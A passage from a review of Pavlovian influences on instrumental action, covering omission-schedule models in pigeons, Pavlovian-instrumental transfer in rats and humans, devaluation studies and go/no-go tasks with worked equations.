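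Lesaint and colleagues also object that the model reproduces Williams and Williams's first experiment but not their later ones, in which pigeons pecked a harmless second key and largely ignored a key that was always lit. With several keys there are several ways to peck, and the model has no rule for which counts as the built-in response or how large a bonus each should get.

Lesaint and colleagues' own model keeps the weighted sum but gives each object its own value. The harmless key gets a higher value than the key that cancels the grain, because grain follows it even after a peck, and the simulated birds move their pecks there. Lesaint and colleagues assume that a cue loses value when it stays on between trials, which would explain why birds neglect the permanently lit key. They set the weight on object values at 0.9 to imitate most of Williams and Williams's pigeons and at 0.2 to imitate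 those of Sanabria and colleagues. They chose these weights by hand to match the general pattern, so the match shows only that one mechanism could produce both results. Still, it suggests that the pull comes from the value of a particular object, whereas the 2006 model uses one value for the whole situation.

### A lit cue in a maze

A pigeon at a key has few options, so to show how a reward cue could disturb a longer course of action, Dayan and colleagues simulated an agent in a grid of 8 by 12 squares with an n-shaped fence. The agent moves one square at a time in any of four directions, and stays put if it hits the fence or the outer wall. Food worth 1 lies just inside the fence. Its value is multiplied by 0.9 for each step needed to reach it, so food ten steps away is worth 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35.

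The agent already knows the way to the food when a light comes on elsewhere in the maze. The light has come before food in the past, so it is a reward cue and prompts approach. As before, the agent's choice combines the advantage of each move for reaching the food, weighted by 1 − ω, with the advantage of each move for reaching the light, weighted by ω.

When ω is small, the agent walks to the food almost as if the light were off, but when ω is large, it heads for the light from nearly everywhere. At values in between, which one it reaches first depends on where it starts. Dayan and colleagues calculated, for each square, the probability that an agent starting there reaches the light first. The squares with a high probability form a region around the light that grows with ω, and they compare this region to an event horizon.

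A simplified case shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the agent stands in a corridor with food at one end and the light at the other. A step the wrong way costs two extra steps in total, so it reduces the value of a goal by 19 per cent (1 − 0.9²). That is a bigger loss for a nearby goal than for a distant one, so each goal pulls harder on an agent that is close to it. The pulls balance where

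(1 − ω) × 0.9^(steps to food) = ω × 0.9^(steps to light)

With ω at 0.5, the agent tends towards whichever goal is closer. With ω at 0.4, it tends towards the light only if the light is at least four steps closer than the food. With ω at 0.6, it tends towards the light even if the light is three steps farther away. With ω at 0.8, it does so even if the light is thirteen steps farther away, which would cover most of a grid this small.

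The captured region grows with ω almost by assumption, since ω is the weight on approaching the light. The effect of position is more informative. With fixed values and a fixed ω, an agent can look sensible in one square and distractible in the next, and a cue can draw it off course from far away.

The maze also differs from the pigeon model in a way that weakens it as evidence. Its Pavlovian response is a complete route to the light, around the fence where necessary, rather than one fixed action. Dayan and colleagues concede that the scores behind this route are "rather instrumental", and say they used them as a convenient stand-in for moving straight towards the light. Real approach behaviour may be cruder, and they cite Köhler's observations of dogs with food on the far side of a bent fence. The dogs ran around the fence and ate when he released them far enough from the food, but when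 he released them close to the fence, they ran straight at the food and failed to reach it.

### What the model leaves out

Dayan and colleagues note that they did not simulate Pavlovian-instrumental transfer, in which a separately trained reward cue makes an animal work harder at an action that the cue never accompanied. In the model, v can promote only the action labelled as built in, so it cannot invigorate a different one. They also left open whether v changes with an animal's hunger or thirst without new learning.

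The maze agent does no learning either. Dayan and colleagues expected learning there to raise the same issues as in the pigeon model, but later simulations suggest a further problem. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) let agents learn in grid mazes while a Pavlovian bias pushed them away from places that predicted pain. One maze had a reward of 0.1 on the left and a reward of 1 on the right, behind squares where an agent lost at least 0.5 crossing. Agents with a stronger bias avoided those squares, so they learned less about the value of the route to the larger reward. The pigeon in the earlier model tries both of its actions often enough to value them correctly, but in a larger task the bias can keep an agent from getting the experience it needs to do this.

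The equations cover only reward. Punishment is harder to model, because animals respond to threats in several ways and the modeller has to decide which response gets the bonus. Dayan and colleagues mention a report that squirrel monkeys bit a restraining leash more when the experimenters punished them for biting it. Mahajan and colleagues avoided the difficulty by allowing only withdrawal. Their agents learn to predict punishment and add that prediction, weighted by ω, to the score for withdrawing.

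The largest gap is that the 2006 model sets ω without explaining its value, even though ω determines whether the bird loses a twentieth of its grain or most of it. Dayan and colleagues expect ω to be fairly high by default because evolution has tested the built-in responses over a long time. They suggest that a higher control process, which they liken to the will, could lower ω, or that the animal could adjust it by tracking how well each kind of control has worked.

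Dorfman and Gershman turned that last idea into a rule. Their learner sets ω to the probability that actions make no difference to reward. It updates that probability after every trial, based on whether its Pavlovian or instrumental part predicted the outcome better.

To apply this rule to an omission schedule, suppose a pigeon pecks on half of the trials and has learned all the values. The stimulus alone gives each outcome a probability of one half, while the stimulus and action together predict it almost perfectly. Each trial therefore halves the odds that reward is uncontrollable. If the odds start even, after ten trials they are about 1 to 1,000, ω is close to zero, and the bird should stop pecking. That would fit the pigeons that nearly gave up, but not those that pecked for more than 1,000 trials. Dorfman and Gershman tested their rule on people and left its extension to such schedules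 for future work.

Mahajan and colleagues use a simpler rule, in which ω rises and falls with the average size of recent prediction errors. The bias is then strongest in unfamiliar surroundings and fades as outcomes become predictable.

### Does misbehaviour grow as habits form?

Breland and Breland's pigs carried coins well for weeks before they began to drop and root them. The 2006 equations don't produce this pattern. With ω fixed and all values starting at zero, a simulated bird's average performance may fall below chance, but it doesn't become good and then get worse.

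Dayan and colleagues attribute the delay to practised actions becoming habits. They argue that a goal-directed controller dominates early in training and can predict that rooting the coin will delay the food, which makes the urge easier for the animal to suppress. With practice, control passes to habits, which rely on stored scores for actions, and the Pavlovian push competes with these scores on equal terms. They therefore predict that Pavlovian misbehaviour will mainly affect habits and grow as habits form. To test this, they propose damaging the brain areas that support one controller or the other, such as parts of the prefrontal cortex or the dorsal striatum, and measuring whether the misbehaviour changes.

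*Changes in the Influence of Alcohol-Paired Stimuli on Alcohol Seeking* (Corbit and Janak, 2016) gives the prediction some indirect support. Rats were trained to press a lever for alcohol for either two or eight weeks. Earlier work had shown that rats press according to the alcohol's current value after two weeks, but out of habit after eight. All the rats then had the same eight sessions in which one sound signalled alcohol. In the final test, with the lever available but no alcohol, the sound increased pressing in both groups, but more in the rats with eight weeks of practice. The groups pressed at similar rates without the sound and had responded to it equally when it was paired with alcohol, so the longer practice seems to have made the pressing itself easier to influence. The same happened in rats that worked for sugar water.

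The sound encouraged an action that had earned the rats alcohol, so the experiment did not set Pavlovian and instrumental control against each other. In a further experiment, a sound that signalled alcohol had a larger effect on pressing for alcohol after longer training, but a sound that signalled sugar water did not. If the effect depended on value alone, it should have grown for both sounds. An earlier review by Holmes and colleagues, which Corbit and Janak discuss, found that more lever training strengthened such effects only when it came after the training with the cue. The studies in that review used much shorter training and no drug rewards, so the two findings may not conflict.

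Correlational evidence from people also suggests that planning protects against Pavlovian influence. In *Don't Think, Just Feel the Music* (2016), 243 participants took one test of how much reward cues interfered with their choices and another of how much they planned ahead. Those who showed more interference planned less, but a third factor could produce both tendencies.

Planning may not fully protect against Pavlovian responses, since they can also affect the planning itself. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, asked people to plan sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. When participants came to a large loss while thinking through a sequence, they stopped considering what came after it, even when this was overwhelmingly to their disadvantage. Huys and colleagues, who include Dayan, interpret this as a Pavlovian reflex triggered by an imagined loss.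 *Goals and Habits in the Brain* offers a possible explanation. If each step of planning is a kind of internal action, a predicted loss could inhibit that step just as a real threat inhibits movement. A goal-directed controller could then fail to foresee the harm done by a Pavlovian response because the same kind of response had already cut its planning short.

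## How do reward cues change actions they were never paired with?

A pigeon will peck a lit key that predicts food, but reward cues can also change actions aimed at something other than the cue. A rat that has learned that a tone precedes food will press a lever more often when it hears the tone, even if it has never heard the tone while pressing before. This effect is called Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT). Dayan and colleagues did not simulate it in their 2006 model.

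### Training the cue and the action separately

Lewon and Domjan describe an early experiment of this kind by Estes. Rats first heard a tone paired with food in a chamber that had no lever. They then learned to press a lever for food, without the tone. In the final test, they had the lever and heard the tone from time to time, but no food came. They pressed the lever more during the tone than without it.

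Estes's rats had no lever while they learned about the tone, heard no tone while they learned to press, and got no food during the test. If food had ever followed a press made during the tone, the tone could have become a signal that pressing produces food, and transfer would have been hard to tell from ordinary instrumental learning. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and cue-guided behavior in humans* gives this reason for withholding reward when people take the test. The design also rules out a simple habit, since the rats had never practised pressing in response to the tone.

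Berg, Espinelli Amorim and colleagues (2026) note in *Dawn of the dread* that experiments with rats usually use sounds as cues, because a rat approaching a light isn't pressing the lever.

An invented example shows the two forms of transfer. A rat learns that the left lever earns food pellets and the right lever earns sugar water. In separate sessions, it learns that a tone precedes pellets, a hiss precedes sugar water, and a series of clicks precedes a starch solution that neither lever earns. In the test, the rat has both levers but gets no food. The table gives made-up numbers for its presses per minute.

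| Sound | Left lever (pellets) | Right lever (sugar water) |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 3 |
| Clicks (starch) | 5 | 5 |
| Tone (pellets) | 8 | 3 |
| Hiss (sugar water) | 3 | 8 |

The clicks signal starch, which neither lever has ever produced, yet they add two presses a minute on each lever. This general Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT) is a broad increase in responding. The tone adds five presses a minute on the left lever and none on the right. This is specific PIT, in which a cue favours the action that earns the same outcome. It is usually measured as the difference between the two levers, which here is five presses a minute.

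In real experiments, the tone often doesn't raise pressing on the right lever, even though it predicts food just as the clicks do. Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, suggest that a cue that brings one action to mind also inhibits the alternatives, though they add that nobody understands this inhibition well.

### Damage to two parts of the amygdala

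Corbit and Balleine wanted to settle a disagreement between laboratories about which part of the amygdala PIT depends on. The amygdala is a structure deep in each side of the brain that is important for learning about rewards and threats. Some researchers had found that damage to its basolateral part abolished PIT. Others had found that this damage had no effect on PIT, but that damage to the amygdala's central nucleus abolished it. The first group had trained rats with two actions and two foods, while the second had used a single lever and a single reward cue. Corbit and Balleine suspected that the two groups had measured different forms of transfer.

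They therefore measured both forms in the same animals, with two levers, three sounds and three foods, as in the invented example. Ten rats had damage to the basolateral amygdala, ten had damage to the central nucleus, and twelve had a sham operation. All three groups learned to press the levers and to expect food after the sounds. In silence, they pressed at similar rates, between 2.5 and 3.6 times a minute.

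The rats with basolateral damage no longer favoured the lever whose food a sound predicted, but they still pressed more when they heard the sound for the third food. The rats with central damage still favoured the matching lever, but they no longer pressed more when they heard the sound for the third food.

This result is hard to explain if specific PIT is just general PIT directed at one lever, because damage that removed the general effect should then have removed the specific one too. The two effects may still overlap, since specific PIT was numerically smaller in rats with central amygdala damage than in intact rats. Corbit and Balleine also operated before any training, so the damage may have changed what the rats learned about the sounds and levers, not just how they used that learning in the test.

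In another experiment, Corbit and Balleine let rats eat their fill of one food and then choose between the levers. Intact rats and rats with central damage pressed less for the food they had just eaten. Rats with basolateral damage pressed the two levers about equally. But when given the foods themselves, they ate less of the one they had just eaten, so they could tell the foods apart and were full of one. They seem to have lost the ability to use that information when choosing between levers.

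### Cues for food a rat no longer wants

If general PIT comes from motivation and specific PIT from knowing which food a cue predicts, a full stomach should affect the two differently. *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer* (Lingawi et al., 2022) checked this by feeding rats just before the test.

In an experiment on general PIT, 24 rats learned that a sound predicted one kind of pellet and that pressing a lever earned another. Before the test, eight rats had free access for an hour to the pellets that the sound predicted, eight had the same access to a third kind not used in training, and eight got no pellets. The sound increased lever pressing only in the rats that had not eaten. The unrelated pellets abolished the effect as well as the predicted ones did, so being full seems to be enough to remove general PIT.

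The rats that had eaten still put their heads into the food cup more often during the sound that predicted food than during a sound that predicted nothing. So the same learned prediction continued to drive them to the food cup after it had stopped increasing their lever pressing.

Lingawi and colleagues tested specific PIT with two sounds, two levers and two foods, using 16 rats in each of two experiments. After the rats had filled up on both foods, they pressed much less overall, but each sound still shifted their pressing towards the matching lever, less strongly than before. When the rats had filled up on only one food, the sound for that food still shifted pressing towards its lever, compared with silence.

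Panayi and Killcross (2022), in *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer*, question whether an hour of eating one food only lowers that food's value. The meal also exposes the animal repeatedly to one taste and texture. Animals habituate to repeated stimuli, so a cue may then be less able to remind them of the food. If specific PIT depends on that reminder, the meal could abolish it for reasons unrelated to value.

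In two experiments by Panayi and Killcross, a sound paired with a food lost its specific effect on lever pressing once rats had eaten their fill of that food. Before playing any sounds, the researchers let the rats press without reward for ten minutes, until they pressed equally little whether the lever had earned the food they had just eaten or the other food. In the clearer of the two experiments, 14 rats had only one lever at a time, so the levers could not compete. When the lever had earned the food the rats still wanted, the sound paired with that food raised pressing more than the other sounds did. When the lever had earned the food they had just eaten, the sound paired with that food raised pressing no more than the others.

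Panayi and Killcross also re-examined Lingawi and colleagues' result for rats that were full of one food. The sound paired with that food had slightly reduced pressing on the other lever but had not raised pressing on the lever that earned the same food, so Panayi and Killcross doubt that the result shows specific PIT. Their habituation account fits both sets of data, but they inferred habituation from the loss of transfer and did not measure it separately.

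Experimenters can avoid this problem by devaluing a food through pairing it with illness. The rat then comes to avoid the food without having eaten for an hour just before the test. Several studies have found that specific PIT survives this treatment, and they are better evidence than the satiety experiments that the effect doesn't depend on the food's current value.

General PIT also survived when Holland used illness to devalue the food that a cue predicted, which seems to contradict the satiety results. Lingawi and colleagues suggest that illness may reduce a food's value less than a large meal does, since Holland's rats kept pressing at nearly their usual rate. Both results also make sense if general PIT depends on hunger rather than on the particular food's value, because a meal of any food reduces hunger, while illness makes the rat dislike one food but leaves it hungry.

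### Why a single number is not enough

General PIT needs only a small addition to the equations of the 2006 model. Suppose predicted reward adds a bonus to every lever, and the rat can also do neither:

score(left) = q(left) + kv

score(right) = q(right) + kv

score(neither) = 0

Here v is the learned value of the cue and k sets how strongly that value energises action. If both action values have fallen to zero after a period without food, softmax choice with µ at 1 gives the rat, in silence, a 33 per cent chance of pressing each lever and a 33 per cent chance of pressing neither. A cue with a kv of 1 raises the chance of pressing each lever to 42 per cent and lowers the chance of pressing neither to 16 per cent. The rat presses more but doesn't prefer either lever, as with the clicks in the invented example. If fullness lowers v or k, the effect shrinks.

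These equations can't produce specific PIT, whatever the values of v and k. The rat in the example likes pellets and sugar water equally, so the tone and the hiss have the same v and must have the same effect on both levers. A larger v doesn't help, because it raises both scores together. For the tone to favour the left lever, the rat must know that the tone predicts pellets in particular and that the left lever earns them.

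The simplest repair is to let the bonus depend on a match, m, which is 1 when the action earns the outcome that the cue predicts and 0 when it doesn't:

score(a) = q(a) + k·m(a)

With k at 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the tone raises pressing of the left lever to 58 per cent and leaves pressing of the right lever at 21 per cent, and the hiss does the reverse. The match does not depend on how much the rat wants pellets, which is why specific PIT could persist after the pellets lose their value.

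Psychologists usually explain the match as a chain of associations. The tone brings pellets to mind, and the thought of pellets brings to mind the left lever. Panayi and Killcross describe two ways the second link could form. The rat may have learned that the lever produces pellets and use that association in reverse. Or pellets may become a signal to press the lever, because each pellet in training arrives shortly before the next press on the same lever.

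Value may still determine how vigorously the rat acts on this information. In a model by Balleine and Ostlund, which Lingawi and colleagues favour, the identity of the outcome determines which action the animal selects, and the outcome's current value controls how readily the animal starts it. The model would explain why specific PIT was weaker but still present in rats that had eaten.

Specific PIT therefore limits how far one learned value can explain how reward cues influence actions. The rat may learn everything it knows about the tone from the same food, but part of what it learns is what kind of food to expect, and v doesn't include this information. One model simulates specific PIT with a single learning system, so the effect need not imply separate systems.

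### Threat cues and actions that earn food

Cues that predict punishment can also reduce actions. Lewon and Domjan recount an experiment by Estes and Skinner in which rats pressed a lever for food while a tone occasionally sounded and ended with a brief shock. After a few pairings, the rats almost stopped pressing during the tone and started again when it was over, although pressing earned as much food as before. Psychologists call this conditioned suppression. The shock came whether or not the rats pressed, so they lost food by stopping and were no safer.

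The usual measure is the suppression ratio:

responses during the cue / (responses during the cue + responses in an equal period before it)

A rat that licks a spout 40 times before the tone and 10 times during it has a ratio of 10/50, or 0.2. A ratio of 0.5 means that the cue made no difference, and 0 means that the rat stopped completely. The cue suppresses the action only if the threat is strong enough. In *Ethograms reveal a fear conditioned visual cue to organize diverse behaviors*, rats poked their noses into a port for food. A light that predicted shocks of 0.15 or 0.25 milliamps did not suppress the poking, but a light that predicted stronger shocks did.

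A cue for shock may suppress rewarded actions by more than making rats freeze, though freezing does stop them from pressing a lever. Campese, Gonzaga and colleagues (2015) provide some evidence for this in *Modulation of instrumental responding by a conditioned threat stimulus*. They taught rats to lick a spout for sugar water and paired a tone with shock three times. In one group they then damaged the lateral amygdala on one side of the brain and the central amygdala on the other, so the two areas could not work together on either side. Control rats had both injuries on the same side, leaving the other side intact. Freezing to the tone fell by a similar amount in both groups, but the tone suppressed licking less in the rats with disconnected areas. The study had only eight of these rats and seven controls, so the difference between freezing and suppression needs confirming.

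Threat cues can also make rats more active. In earlier experiments by the same laboratory, a tone paired with shock made rats run between the two halves of a box more often when running postponed shocks. Campese and colleagues trained four rats to make the same movement for food, and the tone reduced it. Neither a single negative value that slows all actions nor a reflex that stops the animal would explain these opposite effects on the same movement.

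A cue's effect on an action seems to depend on the action's purpose. Eder and Mitschke (2025), in *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer of control over fight or flight decisions*, summarise a common explanation, which assumes one motivational system for rewards and another for threats. On this account, a cue that activates one system strengthens that system's actions and interferes with the other's. A tone that predicts shock would then strengthen running away from shocks and interfere with running to get food.

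### Do people follow the cue or a belief about it?

People show both forms of transfer. In the task used in *Extinction of outcome-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (González, Garre-Frutos and colleagues, 2025), participants press one of two keys to tilt a picture of a vending machine, and each direction releases a different snack. They then watch the machine light up in various colours, each followed by a particular snack or by nothing. In the test, the colours appear again while participants tilt the machine without seeing what falls out. They tend to tilt it in the direction that had released the snack paired with the current colour.

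The same chain of associations as in rats could explain this. But participants are told that each colour shows what the machine contains, so someone who sees the colour for crisps may conclude that the machine is now full of crisps and tilt it the way that releases them. *Human appetitive Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* (Mahlberg, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence and favours an explanation of this kind, in which the effect depends on which outcome people think is available and how much they want it.

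The belief can also be mistaken. In Eder and colleagues' stock-market task, participants pressed keys to earn three fictitious currencies while the logos of companies that traded in those currencies appeared on the screen. They were told that the companies' trades did not affect their own profits, yet each logo increased pressing for its currency. An automatic link would easily explain this. On the belief-based account, participants must have thought the logos were informative anyway, or followed them because they had no better guide. All the currencies were worth the same, so following the logos did not reduce their earnings.

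Devaluing the snack should distinguish between the explanations. People who believe crisps are available have no reason to work for them if they don't want them, but an automatic link from cue to snack to key should still operate. Supporters of the automatic link cite studies in which cues kept their effect after devaluation. In one, participants ate their fill of either popcorn or Smarties, and the cues continued to influence their choices as before.

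Such tests share a weakness with the rat experiments. Once one outcome loses its value, people prefer the other key even without a cue, which changes how much a cue can shift their choices. *Goal-directed control in Pavlovian-instrumental transfer* (Seabrooke, Hogarth and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by having each of two keys earn two outcomes and then devaluing one outcome from each. The keys remained equally attractive, and each cue signalled only one outcome. Cues for the outcomes that had kept their value led people to choose the matching key more often, but cues for the devalued outcomes did not. The data for the devalued outcomes were about 3.4 times as likely if the cues had no effect as if they had one.

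The stock-market experiment in *Motivational control of habits* (Eder, Mitschke and colleagues, 2025) gave a similar result with a more drastic loss of value. After a first test, 41 participants learned that a financial crisis had made one of the currencies worthless. They then pressed the key for that currency about once during the eight seconds a neutral logo was on the screen, down from an average of 9.7 times in the first test. The worthless currency's logo no longer reliably increased pressing, while the logos for the other two currencies had the same effect as before.

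The link could still be automatic if people suppress it when following it would put them at a disadvantage. Eder and colleagues expected such suppression, so they predicted more activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a brain area associated with deciding how much control to exert, when the logo for the worthless currency appeared. Activity there fell instead. This counts against effortful suppression, provided that activity in this area is a good indicator of control. The behavioural result also does not rule out a small remaining effect, because the estimate for the worthless currency was slightly above zero and a sample of 41 people is too small to exclude one.

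The strength of the devaluation probably explains part of the disagreement. Someone who has eaten a lot of chocolate may still want a little more, whereas worthless money has no use. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits. Eder and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a foul-tasting additive spoiled a lemonade that participants had been working for. The cue for the lemonade lost its effect when participants had to drink the lemonade straight after the test, but not when they could put it off. This difference is hard to explain if the link between cue and action is automatic.

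### Fight, flight and zombies

Instructions test beliefs more directly, because they can change what people think without new training. In Eder and Mitschke's experiments, participants learned to fight one kind of monster and run from another, and separately learned which monster lived in which landscape. They then saw only the landscapes and chose how to defend themselves.

In the first experiment, 86 people made an average of 120 fight responses and 33 flight responses in the landscape of the monster they had learned to fight. In the landscape of the other monster, they made 113 flight responses and 29 fight responses. The landscapes also had a small general effect, with participants making 288 defensive responses of either kind in landscapes that predicted unfamiliar monsters and 270 in those that predicted harmless objects.

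In Eder and Mitschke's second experiment, a one-sentence instruction reversed the transfer effect. After training, they told some participants that the monsters had adapted and that the opposite defence would now work. These participants chose to fight on 28 per cent of trials in the first monster's landscape and 60 per cent in the second's, compared with 61 and 43 per cent among participants given the usual instructions.

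An automatic link could still have helped people who followed the usual instructions and hindered those who had to do the opposite. If so, the reversed effect should be smaller than the normal one. It was larger in this experiment and smaller in a third one with 83 people, but neither difference was statistically reliable. Eder and Mitschke review other experiments that give the automatic link more support. When participants had to keep extra information in mind during the test, ordinary transfer persisted but reversed transfer disappeared. This may show that the ordinary effect needs little thought, or only that a reversed rule is harder to apply.

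These tasks favour deliberate reasoning. Participants had few relationships to remember, trained until they could state every one correctly, and faced no monster that could hurt them. The experiments show that beliefs can control specific PIT in people under such conditions, but not that they do so when someone is tired or frightened, or has learned a cue over years. The belief-based account also has difficulty explaining why, in the ordinary tasks, specific PIT often survives after people have repeatedly seen the cue without its outcome, which should weaken their belief that the outcome is available.

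General PIT may depend less on such reasoning. In the third fight-or-flight experiment, warnings of especially dangerous monsters made participants respond slightly more overall, but with the usual instructions, participants relied less on which monster the landscape predicted. They also chose flight more often, perhaps because fighting a very dangerous monster seemed riskier.

Berg and colleagues examined both forms of transfer in 196 people, some of whom did the task in virtual reality. General PIT was larger in virtual reality, while specific PIT was about the same. With pictures as cues and snacks as rewards, for example, the average general PIT score was 1.49 on an ordinary screen and 2.46 in a headset, while the average specific PIT scores were 2.26 and 2.21. In the aversive version, participants collected pills to cure themselves of a zombie virus. Some first sat through a scene with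 crawling spiders or filthy rooms, and others looked at a cherry tree. The frightening scenes raised reported fear and disgust but made no reliable difference to either form of transfer.

The effect of virtual reality was small and only just reached statistical significance. The headset groups also used different buttons, and most of them did the zombie task, so something other than immersion may have caused the difference. The study weakly supports the idea that general PIT in people depends on arousal, and it doesn't show that threat increases general PIT.

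### When transfer costs something

In most PIT tests, following the cue does no harm. The two levers or keys earned equally good outcomes in training, and neither earns anything during the test, so a rat that presses the left lever because it hears the tone wastes only a little effort.

Transfer can help when the cue carries information relevant to the choice. Someone who enters the territory of a monster they should avoid benefits from preparing to run, even if they have never practised running there. The smell of a bakery can lead a hungry person to food along a route they learned for other reasons. A general boost to action is also useful if signs of food usually mean that effort will be rewarded.

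A cue's influence becomes a conflict when it draws effort to an action that isn't worth taking. If a cue draws a rat to the lever for a food it has had enough of, the rat has less time to work for the food it still wants. Estes and Skinner's rats gave up food during a tone that signalled a shock they could not prevent. The harm can be much greater for people with addictions, and *When cues take the wheel* uses Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT) to describe how cues influence choices in alcohol, binge-eating, gambling and gaming disorders. A beer advertisement may strengthen the urge to buy a drink in someone who has decided to stop drinking, even though they learned to buy drinks long before they saw it.

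Whether this is a conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control depends on why the person reaches for the drink. If the advertisement makes them want any reward more, or triggers the habit of buying beer by bringing beer to mind, the cue works against their decision. If it makes them think that beer is available and worth having just now, they are choosing an action for its expected result, and any error is in their belief. Standard PIT tests can't measure how strongly a cue would push someone towards an action that loses them something, because no response in these tests earns or loses anything. Go/no-go tasks can, since they reward people for holding back when a cue prompts them to act.

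## How strong is the Pavlovian pull in people, and what weakens it?

In a go/no-go task, a person sees a cue and then either presses a button or does nothing. In *Go and no-go learning in reward and punishment*, Guitart-Masip, Huys and colleagues (2012) had 47 participants learn by trial and error which response each of four cues required. Two cues offered a chance to win £1, one for pressing and one for holding back. The other two threatened a loss of £1, which participants could avoid by pressing in one case and by holding back in the other.

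If people tend to act when they expect reward and hold back when they expect punishment, two of the cues should be easy, because the Pavlovian response is also the correct one. The other two create a conflict. With one, people learn that a picture leads to money but must hold back to get it, much like a pigeon on an omission schedule. With the other, they expect a loss but must act to prevent it.

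A correct response brought the better outcome on 80 per cent of trials and a wrong one on 20 per cent, so participants had to judge the right response to each cue from many trials, 60 per cue. They pressed correctly more often to win than to avoid a loss, and the reverse was true for holding back. The task had just four picture cues and two responses, yet only 26 of the 47 participants met Guitart-Masip and colleagues' standard for having learned it, which was at least 60 per cent correct overall and 80 per cent correct with every cue in the second half.

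*Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act* used the same kind of task and reports typical scores.

| What the cue requires | Pavlovian tendency | Average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | Press | 87.6% |
| Press to avoid a loss | Withhold | 77.0% |
| Withhold to avoid a loss | Withhold | 77.8% |
| Withhold to win | Press | 58.3% |

Participants averaged 83 per cent correct on the two cues without a conflict and 68 per cent on the two with one, a difference of 15 percentage points. They were also 14 points better when they had to press than when they had to withhold, so a general readiness to press lowered their scores about as much as the Pavlovian bias did. Both tendencies work against withholding to win, where participants did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

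### Splitting a choice into its parts

Guitart-Masip and colleagues fitted six models to their participants' choices. The most successful one adds two terms to the action value of pressing:

score(press) = q(press) + b + πv

score(withhold) = q(withhold)

Here b is the go bias, a constant tendency to press, whatever the cue. The cue's learned value, v, is positive for cues that lead to wins and negative for cues that lead to losses, and the Pavlovian parameter, π, sets how strongly v affects pressing. Unlike ω in the 2006 model, π doesn't reduce the influence of the action values. The fitted model also makes a small share of choices random, which the example below leaves out.

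Suppose a participant values a win at 3, and the pressing bias b and the Pavlovian weight π are both 0.5. When the cue requires withholding to win, long training brings q(withhold) to 0.8 × 3, or 2.4, and q(press) to 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. The participant still presses on some trials, so the cue's value v settles at about 1.7. Pressing then scores 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.95, against 2.4 for withholding. Under softmax choice, this difference of 0.45 gives a 61 per cent chance of withholding. Without the Pavlovian term, the chance would be 79 per cent.

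The same calculation for all four cues gives the following long-run scores.

| What the cue requires | Correct if π = 0 | Correct if π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win | 91% | 97% |
| Press to avoid a loss | 91% | 87% |
| Withhold to avoid a loss | 79% | 85% |
| Withhold to win | 79% | 61% |

Although the parameters are invented, the last column has much the same pattern as the real scores. It also shows that the same π can do more harm with one conflict cue than with the other. As with the pigeons, winning raises v and strengthens the urge to press. Successfully avoiding losses moves v towards zero, leaving little threat to inhibit pressing.

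### A reflex, or lopsided learning?

People might also show this pattern because they learn "press and win" faster than "wait and win". They readily believe that a press earned a reward, but less readily credit a reward to doing nothing, or blame a loss on it. Someone who learns this way will come to press more for wins and less to avoid losses, even if v has no direct effect on their choices. When there is only one button, the two explanations predict nearly the same behaviour.

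Swart, Froböse and colleagues (2017), in *Catecholaminergic challenge uncovers distinct Pavlovian and instrumental mechanisms of motivated (in)action*, added a second button to distinguish an urge to act from faster learning after rewarded presses. Each of eight cues had one correct response: press left, press right or withhold. An urge to act should make people press both buttons more, including the wrong one, whereas faster learning should mainly increase presses of the rewarded button. Participants could also see from a cue's green or red edge whether it could bring a win or a loss, so an urge to act could appear before they had learned anything.

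The 99 participants included in the analysis pressed more for win cues from the first trial, which learning cannot explain. They made more correct and more wrong presses for these cues. But the best-fitting model included a learning bias as well as a response bias, π. Its typical learning rate was 0.034 after a rewarded press, 0.008 after a punished failure to press, and 0.021 otherwise. Including the learning bias reduced the median π from 0.47 to 0.12, so much of the Pavlovian bias estimated with the standard model may be biased learning.

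In *Frontal network dynamics reflect neurocomputational mechanisms for reducing maladaptive biases*, Swart, Frank and colleagues (2018) again found both biases in 34 people, but the median π fell only from 0.6 to 0.4. A model with only the response bias also fitted better than one with only the learning bias, whereas in the 2017 study it had fitted slightly worse. The two experiments therefore support the existence of both biases but give conflicting evidence about which is larger. The response bias matters most at the start, before people have learned which response is correct, while the effect of the learning bias builds up with each outcome.

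Most studies of what strengthens or weakens the Pavlovian bias use a single button. A change in their scores could come from either source.

### What the threat of a loss does

The best response to a threat depends on how close it is and whether there is a way out. A rabbit that sees a distant fox may escape notice by keeping still. Once the fox charges, the rabbit should run, and if it is caught, it may only be able to kick. The same negative prediction can therefore lead to freezing, flight or attack. Guitart-Masip and colleagues link inhibition to punishments that are still some way off, which arguably include a £1 loss a few seconds away.

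The go/no-go task measures only how threat inhibits action. If a cue made someone want to flee, they might press sooner, and the standard model would count this as a weak Pavlovian bias. The task also can't distinguish freezing from hesitation. Losing a little money is only a mild threat, and *Causal role of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* used electric shocks instead to make the punishment more effective.

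Even the prospect of a mild loss makes people less likely to act. In the scores above, participants pressed correctly on 77 per cent of trials when they had to avoid a loss and on 88 per cent when they could win. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, Guitart-Masip and colleagues told participants the rules and trained them until they rarely made mistakes. The prospect of a loss still interfered with pressing, but the prospect of a win no longer interfered with withholding a press. The worked example predicts the opposite, because its v is close to zero when someone reliably avoids losses. The model may therefore need separate parameters for approach and withdrawal, or a threat may keep its effect even when the person expects to avoid it.

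Some evidence links the tendency to withdraw from punishment to serotonin. Guitart-Masip and colleagues cite a study in which punishment no longer inhibited people's responses after a diet low in tryptophan, which the body needs to make serotonin. They suggest that dopamine matters more for the effects of reward.

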